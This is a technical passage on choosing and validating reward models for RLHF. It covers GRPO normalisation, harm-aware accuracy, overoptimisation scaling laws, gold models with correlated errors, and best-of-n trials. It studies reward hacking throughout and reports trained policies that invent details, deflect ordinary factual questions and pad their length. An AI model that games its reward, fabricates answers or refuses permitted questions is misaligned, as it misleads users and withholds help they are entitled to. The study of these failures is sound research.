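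GRPO changes the argument more, because it divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's scores. The best response is then 1.34 standard deviations above average under both A and B, so the two candidates give identical updates. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two responses per prompt, GRPO keeps only the sign of the score difference.

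Low spread can still do damage if the real differences are small compared with the reward model's errors. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.3. They make up about 8% of the variance in scores on a prompt where real quality differences have a standard deviation of 1, but 90% on a prompt where that standard deviation is 0.1. GRPO enlarges the scores on the second prompt until both prompts have the same influence on training. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, under this kind of normalisation, the minimum noise in a prompt's gradient estimate is inversely proportional to its reward variance, so with the same underlying noise, a prompt with a quarter of the variance has four times the minimum noise.

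*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports the effect of removing the division by the standard deviation. With a Bradley–Terry-style reward model, the change raised the policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of chat prompts, from 48.7% to 52.6%. On creative writing prompts from another test, the win rate rose from 61.1% to 68.1%. For mathematics, where a program marked each answer right or wrong, the division made little difference.

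Razin and colleagues also ran their four public reward models with GRPO, using two responses per prompt. For the fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B policy, the gains in gold reward ranged only from 0.274 to 0.290, and the Tulu model's lead disappeared. For a Pythia 1B policy, the reward model with the narrowest spread did best. Someone training with GRPO should therefore give less weight to spread alone and more to whether the candidate ranks the policy's own responses correctly.

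### Errors that do no harm or even help

Shang and colleagues start from the same rule, that a response gains or loses weight according to its probability and how far its score is above or below average. They use this rule to classify a reward model's errors as harmful, benign or beneficial.

| Error | Usual effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad response gets a higher score than the best one | Harmful: the policy can learn to write it |
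| A common bad response gets an above-average score, but below the best one's | Harmful: the policy can get stuck on it |
| A response gets a wrong score that is below the policy's average | Benign, unless it was the best response |
| A response that the policy almost never writes gets a wrong score | Benign, if training is short enough |
| A common mediocre response gets a low score | Beneficial: the policy can reach the best response sooner |

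The beneficial case is the surprising one. Suppose the policy writes the best response 5% of the time, a mediocre response 50% of the time, and bad responses the remaining 45%. Their true rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1, so the average reward is 0.05 + 0.40 − 0.45 = 0.

If the policy is trained on the true reward, the upward push is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 on the mediocre response but only 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 on the best one, so the mediocre response comes to dominate. By the time the policy writes the mediocre response 98% of the time and the best response 2% of the time, the average reward is 0.804 and the push on the best response has shrunk to about 0.004.

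Now suppose the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response −1. The average starts at −0.9, so the push on the best response is 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095, and training pushes the mediocre response down. When Shang and colleagues simulated this case, the policy moved straight to the best response.

They prove that the time saved grows without limit as the best response becomes rarer, but the guaranteed ratio between the two training times grows slowly. Ignoring constants, it is less than three when the best response starts with a probability of one in a million. The proof also assumes that learning one response has no direct effect on the others. If the mediocre and best responses are similar, learning one can help with learning the other, so a low score for the mediocre one may slow training.

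This example also shows why measuring spread once is not enough. At the start, the true reward has a variance of 0.82 and the faulty one has a variance of 0.19, yet training with the faulty one is faster. The spread under the true reward collapses later, when the policy almost always writes the mediocre response.

Shang and colleagues saw a similar effect in a real language model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints in each response, such as starting with a verb. When one constraint was much easier than the other and each earned half a point, the policy learned only the easy one. When the policy earned a point only for satisfying both, it learned both in about half the runs and neither in the rest. Withholding partial credit is therefore risky when fully correct responses are rare.

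### Harm-aware accuracy

Ordinary accuracy penalises every wrong ranking equally. Harm-aware accuracy, which Shang and colleagues propose, forgives a wrong ranking if every rejected response scores below the policy's average for that prompt. A test example counts as correct when

highest score among the rejected responses < the larger of (score of the chosen response, policy's average score).

Suppose a candidate scores the chosen response 0.2 and the rejected one 0.5. If the policy's own responses average 0.8, the error doesn't count, because training would push the policy away from both. If they average 0.4, the error counts, because training would make the rejected response more likely. Shang and colleagues estimated this average from ten sampled responses per prompt.

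The test of this measure used the 13 reward models and four policies from the start of this section, with RLOO for training and ArmoRM as the gold model. The table shows Spearman correlations with the gain in gold reward, recalculated from the published results. Regret is the share of the best available gain that a developer would lose by choosing the top-scoring candidate.

| Policy | Correlation, ordinary accuracy | Correlation, harm-aware | Regret, ordinary accuracy | Regret, harm-aware |
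|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | −0.11 | just under 0.4 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo 2 1B SFT | −0.21 | −0.18 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3 1.7B Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3% | 3% |

Harm-aware accuracy helped with the two Llama policies but not with the others. Even for those two, the correlations stayed below 0.4, short of the about 0.56 needed for statistical significance with 13 reward models. Both perfect choices were the same reward model, so they are weak evidence of a general advantage. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 prompts predicted the results even less well than accuracy on the training prompts. Giving more weight to responses the policy was likely to write did not consistently help either.

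The measure also depends on how the test responses compare with the policy's. The policy, Qwen3 1.7B Base, had no instruction training, and its average score was probably so low that few rejected test responses fell below it. Almost no errors were forgiven, so the ranking of candidates didn't change. With a strong policy and weak test responses, nearly every error would be forgiven. Harm-aware accuracy is worth computing as a supplement, but a candidate with poor accuracy on the policy's own responses isn't a safe choice even if its harm-aware accuracy is high.

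### Small errors that grow under optimisation

Spread and harm-aware accuracy describe the start of training. The policy can later end up writing responses that were very rare at the start, and a test on ordinary responses may miss the reward model's errors on them.

*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem using the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective, which multiplies each response's original probability by e^(score/β). Suppose one in 1,000 of the policy's responses has a certain flaw. These flawed responses have a true reward of −1, but the reward model scores them 1. All other responses have a true reward of 0 and get the right score. The mean squared error is only 0.004, and only about 0.2% of random pairs include a flawed response, so accuracy barely falls.

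With β at 0.1, the exact solution multiplies the relative weight of the flawed response by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The flawed response then makes up 96% of the policy's output, and the average true reward falls from almost zero to −0.96. A test on 1,000 random responses would have a 37% chance of containing no flawed response.

The claim that errors on rare responses are benign conflicts with this only if we assume that training runs to the end. Shang and colleagues' result covers a limited training time, and for the errors to stay benign, the responses must be exponentially rarer as that time grows. A policy may never reach the flaw in light training, but it probably will in heavy training with a small penalty.

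Higuchi and colleagues treat reward modelling as an exponentially weighted prediction problem. They weight each squared error by e^(true reward/β) instead of taking a plain average over ordinary responses, so errors on the responses that a well-optimised policy would write count most. Since nobody knows the true reward, they study weights based on noisy reward labels and weights based on an existing reward model's scores.

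A low weighted error does not guarantee a small loss in true reward. In the example above, the flawed response has a low true reward, so the ideal weights would give it almost no influence. The bound on the loss in true reward therefore multiplies the weighted error by a coverage factor, which is large when the trained policy produces responses that got little weight in the fit. Basing the weights on an imperfect reward model adds another factor that can enlarge the errors.

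The bounds imply that a smaller β concentrates the policy more on the best responses but also magnifies the reward model's mistakes. A candidate that scores the best responses more reliably can support a smaller β, so it makes sense to compare candidates at the β planned for training. The mathematics covers small two-layer networks with normally distributed inputs and a true reward that depends on a single hidden direction. It explains why ordinary test error can mislead but gives no usable value of β for a language model.

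### What to compute for each candidate

All of these checks can use one set of responses. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) recommends sampling about 16 responses from the current policy for each of a few hundred prompts, using the generation settings planned for training. With 300 prompts, every candidate can score the same 4,800 responses. The scores should be normalised exactly as they will be in training.

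For each candidate, a developer can compute:

- the average spread within prompts, together with the share of prompts where it is close to zero, since an average can hide a candidate that barely separates responses on half of them;
- accuracy on pairs of these responses, with labels from people or a trusted judge;
- harm-aware accuracy on the validation set, using the average score for each prompt, which requires sampling responses to the validation prompts;
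- the quality of the highest-scoring responses, because training will make these more common.

A candidate with high accuracy and very low spread may only need a different normalisation or more training. A candidate with wide spread and low accuracy on the policy's responses is more dangerous, because the policy will quickly learn the wrong things.

These figures describe a candidate together with a policy, so a developer has to recompute them for each starting policy. They also go out of date during training. If the policy's average score rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the wrong ranking in the earlier example stops being harmful. Spread can collapse as the policy converges on one kind of response, and flawed responses that were too rare to sample at the start can become common. Repeating the measurement at intermediate checkpoints requires only new samples, new scores, and labels for some of the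 new pairs.

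## Using a gold model in place of people

A gold model stands in for the target. It can score every response at every stage of optimisation, which would be expensive with human raters, so a developer can see quality rise and fall while the proxy reward keeps climbing. Several of the experiments described above depended on a gold model. Their results carry over to people only if the gold model's mistakes differ from those of the reward models it is used to check.

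### The original experiment

Gao and colleagues introduced this design with GPT-3 models. Their gold model was a reward model with 6 billion parameters from earlier work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The experiment had four steps:

1. A policy wrote two responses to each prompt, and the gold model labelled the one it scored higher as preferred. This gave 100,000 labelled pairs, and the team held back 10% of them for validation.
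2. The team trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels.
3. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, with best-of-n and with PPO. The main PPO runs had no KL penalty.
4. The gold model scored the optimised policy's responses at increasing distances from the starting policy.

The team scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1, so a gain of 1 is one standard deviation.

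One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 picked a description of a tornado. Its proxy score was 0.90, compared with 0.23 for the sponge, but its gold score was −0.34. Best-of-30,000 picked an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. Scores on single prompts are this erratic, but the average over many prompts follows a smooth curve.

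### The fitted curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the average gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The team fitted α and β separately for each optimiser. This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty, which usually has the same symbol. In best-of-n, α is the rate at which the gold score first rises, and β measures how quickly further optimisation reduces the gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The formula for the reinforcement learning curve has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right very close to that point.

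The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller β with both optimisers. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted proxies of all sizes. Two reinforcement learning curves with the same α cross only at d = 1, so the proxy with the smaller β is always better beyond 1 nat.

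More training data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, but the coefficients followed no similarly regular trend. With fewer than about 2,000 pairs, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the data didn't help. Averaged across proxy sizes, the validation loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 pairs and 0.684 after four, but 0.655 after one pass over 8,000. There was also weak evidence that reward models with the same validation loss hold up equally well under optimisation, regardless of model size or amount of training data.

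The gold score peaked at nearly the same distance for the 1.2-billion and 6-billion-parameter policies, although the larger one gained less. A small policy may therefore be enough to locate the peak, but the team tried only two sizes. Distances can't be compared between optimisers, because PPO moved the policy much further than best-of-n for the same gain.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reproduced the overall pattern with open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, a paper mainly about combining several reward models. Single reward models still overoptimised when the researchers mislabelled 25% of the training pairs to imitate disagreement between human raters.

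Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, re-examined the effect of the amount of training data with newer models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached in best-of-n, with n up to 8,192. This peak score grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variance, but a curve that grew with log M explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain. A curve that grew with the square root of M explained only 80%.

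They also proved an upper limit for a simplified model in which true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With a KL budget of K nats, the gain is at most

σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM)),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow in step with log(pM). Nobody knows p for a real dataset, but it cancels out when comparing two amounts of data. Ten times as many comparisons support about 2.3 more nats, which in best-of-n means about ten times as many samples. A developer who adds optimisation without adding data should expect to pass the peak.

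### Two candidates whose curves cross

Suppose a developer has fitted best-of-n curves for two candidates, A with α = 1.2 and β = 0.30, and B with α = 1.0 and β = 0.15. The curves cross where 1.2 − 0.30d = 1.0 − 0.15d, which gives d = 1.33. This corresponds to a KL divergence of 1.78 nats, or about best-of-15.

| n | d | Gold score with A | Gold score with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
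| 15 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.20 | 1.36 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.14 | 1.54 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.79 | 1.66 |

A is the better choice for light optimisation and B for heavy optimisation. A peaks at d = 2, near n = 147, and then declines, while B would peak only at about n = 180,000. A developer therefore can't choose between them without first deciding how hard to optimise. Someone who compares the two at best-of-4 will pick A, which is the wrong choice if they then optimise much harder.

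The coefficients are easy to estimate because dividing the best-of-n formula by d gives R/d = α − βd, so a plot of R/d against d should be a straight line with intercept α and slope −β. Every candidate can score the same pool of responses. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 GPU hours to generate 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts with a small policy and score them. A pool of 1,000 responses to each of 300 prompts is about a fortieth of that size. The pool gives coefficients only for best-of-n, and the crossing point for PPO may differ.

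A gold score that has started to fall can recover at a larger n. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, present a theorem that the average true reward under best-of-n either moves in one direction or turns exactly once, for any bounded true reward. This is too general as stated. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy score and between the 99th and 99.9th, and 0 everywhere else. The average is then 0.63 at n = 3, 0.28 at n = 20, 0.70 at n = 250 and 0.14 at n = 2,000. The curve does turn only once if the true reward rises and then falls as the proxy score increases, which is the usual picture of overoptimisation. A clear fall is still a good reason to stop increasing n.

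### Training a second reward model on held-out preferences

A less demanding design needs no gold model. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues split their human comparisons into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They optimised policies against the "train" reward model and scored the results with the "test" one. They did this at seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

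The two scores agreed closely early in training. Later, a gap opened at high rewards, and the test model's score was always the lower one. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones. A developer can put the two models' scores on a common scale, run the same check on each candidate, and note the KL divergence at which the scores begin to differ.

Each model uses only half the data, but under the limit of Aouad and colleagues with p = 1, cutting 100,000 comparisons to 50,000 lowers the highest possible gain by only about 3%. After using the check to choose a recipe, the developer can retrain with it on all the data.

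The method catches errors that come from the particular pairs a reward model was trained on, but it misses errors that come from flaws shared by both halves of the data. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the two models may fail in the same way, and one of their own problems shows how this could happen. Some of their early policies answered almost any sensitive question by recommending therapy or professional help. When collecting data on harmlessness, the team had asked people to choose the more harmful response, so the comparisons contained little about what an excellent answer to a harmful request looks like. Both halves of such a dataset lack this information, so the test model would probably have rewarded the same evasive answers.

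### Repeated rounds of training

Developers often deal with overoptimisation by collecting new preferences on the latest policy's responses, training a new reward model and optimising again. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to estimate how much this helps. If α and β stay the same in every round and the distances covered in each round add up, covering a total distance d in k rounds instead of one raises the gold score by βd log k. Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, while going from three to four adds only 0.29βd.

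In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF using a 7-billion-parameter gold model trained to imitate human preferences. The proxy reward models had 70 million and 160 million parameters, and the policy had 410 million. In each of four rounds, the gold model labelled responses to 1,000 instructions, and the researchers then trained a new proxy and ran 6,000 steps of PPO.

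After one round, the gold score collapsed at distances beyond about 200 nats and became negative. In the fourth round, it stayed positive at those distances. Gains shrank after the third round, which is consistent with the formula, and some overoptimisation remained with every method the team tried. Training each new proxy on the preferences from all rounds worked best.

Restarting the policy from its original weights in each round was the most reliable approach. Policies that continued from the previous round's weights often failed to recover if they had already overoptimised. This is evidence against the assumption that distances add up, since the formula describes a policy that continues from where it stopped.

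The choice between candidates also depends on how long each reward model will be used. If a developer plans to replace the reward model after a short round, the early part of the curve matters most, and candidate A in the example above may be the better choice. If one reward model has to last for the whole run, B is safer.

### What a gold model can validate

Gao and colleagues used a gold model both to label the training data and to score the results, so its judgement was the target by definition. This design is well suited to studying how overoptimisation changes with data, model size or the number of rounds. A developer can also use it to compare training recipes, by relabelling the preference pairs with a gold model, training a candidate with each recipe, and checking which candidate can be optimised against for longest before the gold score falls. This method can't be used to choose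 between reward models that have already been trained on human labels.

When a gold model is used to select checkpoints trained on labels it did not produce, it is another imperfect stand-in for people. Its agreement with a checkpoint may mean only that both are wrong in the same way. Gao and colleagues' design leaves out the gap between labels and intent, and they also warn that correlations between reward models could keep their results from transferring to real training. In their experiment, the gold model and the proxies all had the GPT-3 architecture.

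A small calculation shows how much a shared error can matter. Suppose true rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and the gold model adds an error that also has a standard deviation of 1. Candidate A has an independent error of the same size. Candidate B has the gold model's error plus an error of its own with a standard deviation of 0.5. All the errors are normally distributed.

| Candidate | Accuracy by the true reward | True gain from best-of-16 | Gain measured by the gold model |
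|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| B | 73% | 1.18 | 2.36 |

The gold model rates B nearly twice as highly as A, although A is slightly better. More prompts would not correct this. For A, the gold model measures the gain correctly on average even though it is only 75% accurate. Random errors in a gold model average out over many prompts, so when comparing candidates, independence between its errors and the candidates' errors matters more than high accuracy.

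### Where shared errors come from

One source of bias in a reward model is its base model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used ten leading reward models to score single-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love", more than those built on Meta's Llama, which leaned towards words about individual achievement and freedom.

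The difference was already present in the base models. When the team trained one reward model of each family on the same roughly 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Largely removing it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more from another dataset, and even then a gap remained between reward models built on Qwen and those built on the other two. The team tested one-word answers and only a few kinds of values, so the size of the effect on ordinary responses is unclear. But if the gold model and a candidate share a base model, the gold model may well reward a leaning that people do not share.

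Malik and colleagues found a related but smaller effect, in which reward models ranked responses from their own base model or lineage somewhat higher than other reward models did. A shared lineage between policy and reward model seems to help PPO, but the gold model should come from a different lineage. Otherwise, it may favour the same style as the policy and the candidate.

Choosing a judge from another company does not make its errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, but also between more accurate models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same tendency among recent judges. On 400 pairs from RewardBench 2, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, with an average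 correlation of 0.56 between their errors. At an error rate of 8%, when one judge is wrong, a given other judge is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent.

Hossain and colleagues convert such correlations into an effective number of judges. For n judges with an average error correlation of ρ, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The three frontier models count as 1.4 independent judges by this measure, and ten judges based on smaller open models count as about 3.5. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a similar finding by Kohli, in which nine frontier judges from seven model families gave only about two independent votes.

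A gold model may share the reward model's errors even if it is a different type of model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one specialised decision model. Some of these apparent errors may come from the human labels, since the paper lists unstated conventions and disagreement among raters as possible causes.

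Errors were much less correlated between strong and weak judges. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the correlation between a frontier judge and a smaller open one averaged 0.07. A weaker judge is a poor choice for labelling individual pairs, but it can be a useful second gold model for comparing candidates over many prompts.

### Choosing and checking a gold model

A sensible first choice for the gold model is a strong model that has a different base model from the candidates and the policy and was trained on different preference data. The developer should then compare the gold model's choices with human votes on pairs that none of the models has seen. The overlap between its errors and each candidate's is more informative than its overall accuracy.

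Suppose people have carefully labelled 100 pairs. The gold model gets 15 wrong, a candidate gets 25 wrong, and they are both wrong on 9. Independent errors would coincide on about 4 pairs. The correlation between the errors is

(0.09 − 0.15 × 0.25) / √(0.15 × 0.85 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 0.34.

With 100 pairs the standard error is about 0.1, so this is a real overlap, but the sample is too small to distinguish a candidate at 0.3 from one at 0.4. Four hundred pairs would halve the standard error. If the overlap differs greatly between candidates, the gold model's scores are likely to be biased towards the one whose errors resemble its own.

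The test pairs should include responses from optimised policies, because a gold model can agree well with people on ordinary responses and still overrate the same responses as the proxy at high rewards. Prompts on which two candidates pick different responses in best-of-n are useful to sample, since only these affect the comparison. If people prefer the gold model's choice on only about half of these prompts, the gold model is no use for choosing between the two candidates.

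A panel of judges can also have a low average correlation and still make unreliable decisions. Hossain and colleagues reversed the labels on pairs where judges with a strong position bias (favouring a response because of where it appears) had backed the rejected response. With 20% of the labels reversed, the correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the panel look more independent, but its majority decisions became less reliable. A developer should therefore read some of the shared mistakes as well as count them.

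Repeating the comparison with a second gold model takes little extra work because the responses already exist. Shang and colleagues excluded their gold model from the 13 reward models they used for training, then repeated the analysis with another gold model and with a GPT judge, and found similar trends. If two gold models of different lineages prefer the same candidate, the choice is better supported, though their agreement can't reveal an error they share.

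When two gold models disagree, averaging their scores hides the disagreement, which is the most useful information. The developer should first check whether the candidate each one scores highest is the one closest to its own lineage or training data. If so, the developer should give little weight to either result. Otherwise, the developer should find the prompts behind the disagreement and have people judge a sample of them, since at least one gold model must be wrong on those prompts. If the gold models agree on the candidate but their scores peak at different distances, it is safer to stop at the shorter distance.

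## Trying candidates out and forecasting what they will teach

Once a developer has narrowed the candidates to a handful, they can try each one on the policy. Best-of-n takes the least compute, a short training run takes more, and a full run takes the most. They can also forecast which behaviours a candidate will encourage, using only samples from the current policy.

### Best-of-n from one pool of responses

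Every candidate can score the same pool of N responses to each of several hundred prompts, and a gold model has to score it only once. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) sampled 256 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from three small policies.

The same pool gives a result for every n up to N. One could draw n responses at random, keep the one the candidate scores highest, note its gold score and repeat this many times. A formula gives the average over all possible draws directly. Sort the responses to a prompt by the candidate's score, lowest first. The response in position i wins if the draw includes it and the other n − 1 responses all come from the i − 1 below it. The probability of this is

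w_i = C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimate for the prompt is the sum of w_i times the gold score of response i. It is unbiased because n responses picked at random from N independent samples are themselves n independent samples.

Suppose the pool holds four responses. In order of the candidate's score, their gold scores are 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.5.

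| n | Weights | Expected gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0, 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.50 |

The estimate gets noisier as n approaches N, since at n = N only one response per prompt counts. If the gold scores of the selected responses have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error at n = N is 0.07 with 200 prompts and 0.03 with 1,000. Estimates for neighbouring values of n share most of their responses, so a smooth curve can still be imprecise. The best way to compare two candidates is to take the difference between them on each prompt and resample the prompts.

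The curve in the example turns down because the candidate gives its highest score to a middling response. When a real curve turns down, the developer should first check whether the fall is larger than chance would produce. The highest point of a noisy curve is partly luck, which exaggerates the fall, so the developer should locate the peak on half of the prompts and measure the fall on the other half. The developer should then read the responses that the candidate selects at the peak and at the largest n, starting with the prompts with the largest falls. If a few prompts with one shared flaw cause the fall, more training data may fix the candidate. A fall spread over all kinds of prompts is a better reason to choose another candidate.

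A candidate can also look poor before its curve falls. Wang, Du and colleagues put the proxy and gold scores on a common scale, in standard deviations of the starting policies' responses, and computed

capture index = 1 − (gain in gold reward) / (gain in proxy reward).

If the proxy reward rises by 1.5 and the gold reward by 0.9, the index is 0.4. At n = 64, the index averaged 0.42 for reward models trained on 5,000 pairs, 0.25 for 20,000 pairs and 0.17 for 80,000. Ordinary noise accounts for some of this. A reward model with 80% accuracy and purely random errors would have an index of about 0.19 if both scores varied equally within prompts.

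Best-of-n only selects from the starting policy's responses, so it can miss problems that training creates. At n = 256 the KL divergence from the starting policy is at most 4.5 nats, while reinforcement learning in the same experiments went beyond 60. Formatting explained none of the growing gap between proxy and gold reward under best-of-n, but it explained 35% of the gap when a Qwen policy trained for 600 steps with a Qwen-based reward model. A bad best-of-n result is therefore a good reason to drop a candidate, but passing the test doesn't show that the candidate is safe to train with.

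### Short and full training runs

A training run tests the reward model only if everything else stays the same. That includes the starting weights, the prompts and their order, the random seed, the optimiser and its state, the learning rate, the KL penalty, the number of responses per prompt, the length limit and the number of steps. The evaluation also has to use the same prompts and sampling settings for every run.

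The scale of the scores is easy to overlook when comparing reward models. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* reports that one batch of runs was cancelled because one reward model's scores varied 1.35 times as much within prompts as another's. Reward spread affects how fast RLOO changes the policy, so the runs would have mixed the effect of spread with the effect of other differences between the reward models.

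Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a simple comparison of this kind in *EnGRICH*. They trained generative reward models from Gemma 3 12B in several ways, including their own method, which checks the model's written critique against points drawn from human critiques. They then trained copies of one 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy for 100 GRPO steps on the same prompts, changing only the reward model.

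| What earned the reward model its training reward | Average on seven reward model tests | Policy: IFEval | Policy: AlpacaEval 2 | Policy: Arena-Hard v2, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Policy before training) | – | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
| Correct choice only | 67.4 | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
| Correct choice and agreement with human reasons | 66.6 | 83.6 | 40.2 | 18.9 |
| Correct choice and a learned score for the critique | 67.2 | 84.1 | 40.4 | 19.7 |
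| Correct choice and a check of each point (EnGRICH) | 70.3 | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

The most accurate reward model trained the best policy on all three tests, and the least accurate one trained the worst. The evidence that the top policy is better is fairly good. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, it leads the runner-up by 3.0 points, or 16 of the 541 prompts. If the two policies gave different results on 10% of the prompts, that lead is slightly more than two standard errors. The other three trained policies are within three prompts of each other, too close to rank. The published results give one figure per reward model and no spread between training seeds, so the standard error covers only the noise from the choice of prompts.

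The number of seeds depends on how much repeated runs differ. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of s points, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of Δ at the 5% level takes about

16 × (s/Δ)²

runs per candidate. The two PPO policies mentioned earlier whose reward models shared the same listed settings scored 59.5 and 60.3, which gives a rough s of 0.57. Detecting a difference of 1 point would then take about five runs per candidate, and half a point about 20. Three runs of a single candidate estimate s very poorly, since the true value could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. Pooling three runs of each of four candidates narrows this to between 0.7 and 1.9 times.

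Few teams can run each candidate 20 times. A reasonable compromise is to run each shortlisted candidate once, then run the two or three leaders with more seeds. Using the same seeds for every candidate helps if it makes their results rise and fall together, which the developer can check after a few runs.

Short runs can also miss problems that appear later. In one run by Wang, Du and colleagues, the capture index was 0.07 at step 50 and 0.39 at step 600. A trial that ended at step 50 would have suggested that nearly all the proxy gain was real.

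### Length and formatting

Benchmark averages don't show which habits a policy has learned. Length and formatting are sensible first checks because a program can measure both in every response and reward models have often favoured them.

Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the reward gained in PPO came from length. They grouped responses from before and after training by length into 20-token bins, then compared the average reward within each bin. Any gain that remained came from something other than length. On WebGPT, a dataset of questions with long answers, the average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens, and only 2% of the reward gain remained. The remaining share was 27% on synthetic dialogues and 53% on technical questions.

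Singhal and colleagues then trained policies with a reward based only on how close a response came to a target length. AI judges preferred these policies to the starting policy 56% of the time on WebGPT, 64% on the dialogues and 59% on the technical questions. Policies trained with real reward models won 58%, 63% and 58%. Length alone doesn't fully explain this result. Choosing the longest of eight responses from the starting policy won only 48% on WebGPT and 52% on the dialogues, even though those responses were longer than the length-trained policies' responses. They suggest that the KL penalty pushed the policies towards more descriptive answers rather than padding.

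Those experiments used 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, but newer reward models still have similar biases. Wang, Du and colleagues wrote programs that removed one feature at a time from responses, such as headers or a closing summary, while keeping the remaining text word for word, and then scored the responses again. Formatting accounted for 35% and 8% of the growth in the gap between proxy and gold reward for the two policies trained with the Qwen-based reward model. With a Llama-based reward model, it accounted for at most 4%. Length was associated with 14% to 30% of the growth, though this estimate overlaps with the one for formatting. In the combination of policy and reward model where responses lengthened most, they went from 218 to 847 tokens.

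Longer responses are not always worse. The judges preferred the trained policy to the starting policy 67% of the time without a length penalty, and 60% of the time when the team added one. A forecast of longer responses is a reason to look at what the extra text contains rather than to reject the candidate.

The judge in a trial can share the candidate's bias. Wang, Hou and colleagues compared two methods for improving responses. GPT-4 slightly preferred the one that produced longer answers, while people preferred the other by 24 percentage points. The team attributed the disagreement to GPT-4's bias toward long, detailed responses, some of which strayed from the question.

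Some harmful habits are hard to detect with a simple program. The Qwen-based and Llama-based reward models that Wang, Du and colleagues used for training had the same held-out accuracy, 79.8%, but produced policies that behaved very differently. When asked about studies, towns and companies that don't exist, policies trained with the Qwen-based model invented details 97% to 100% of the time, compared with 17% to 30% for those trained with the Llama-based one. But the policies trained with the Llama-based model left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead, compared with 10% to 21% for the starting policies.

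This was partly visible in the reward models' scores before training. The Qwen-based model scored invented details about half a standard deviation or more above an honest admission of uncertainty. The Llama-based model scored the two about equally on the Qwen policy's responses. A small set of unanswerable questions and a small set of easy ones would have revealed more about these candidates than another thousand preference pairs.

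### The covariance forecast

A forecast must account for the policy's own responses as well as what the reward model favours. Training will change a policy's habit only if its responses differ in that habit and those differences correlate with score. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, a later paper from the same group, combines both factors in one number.

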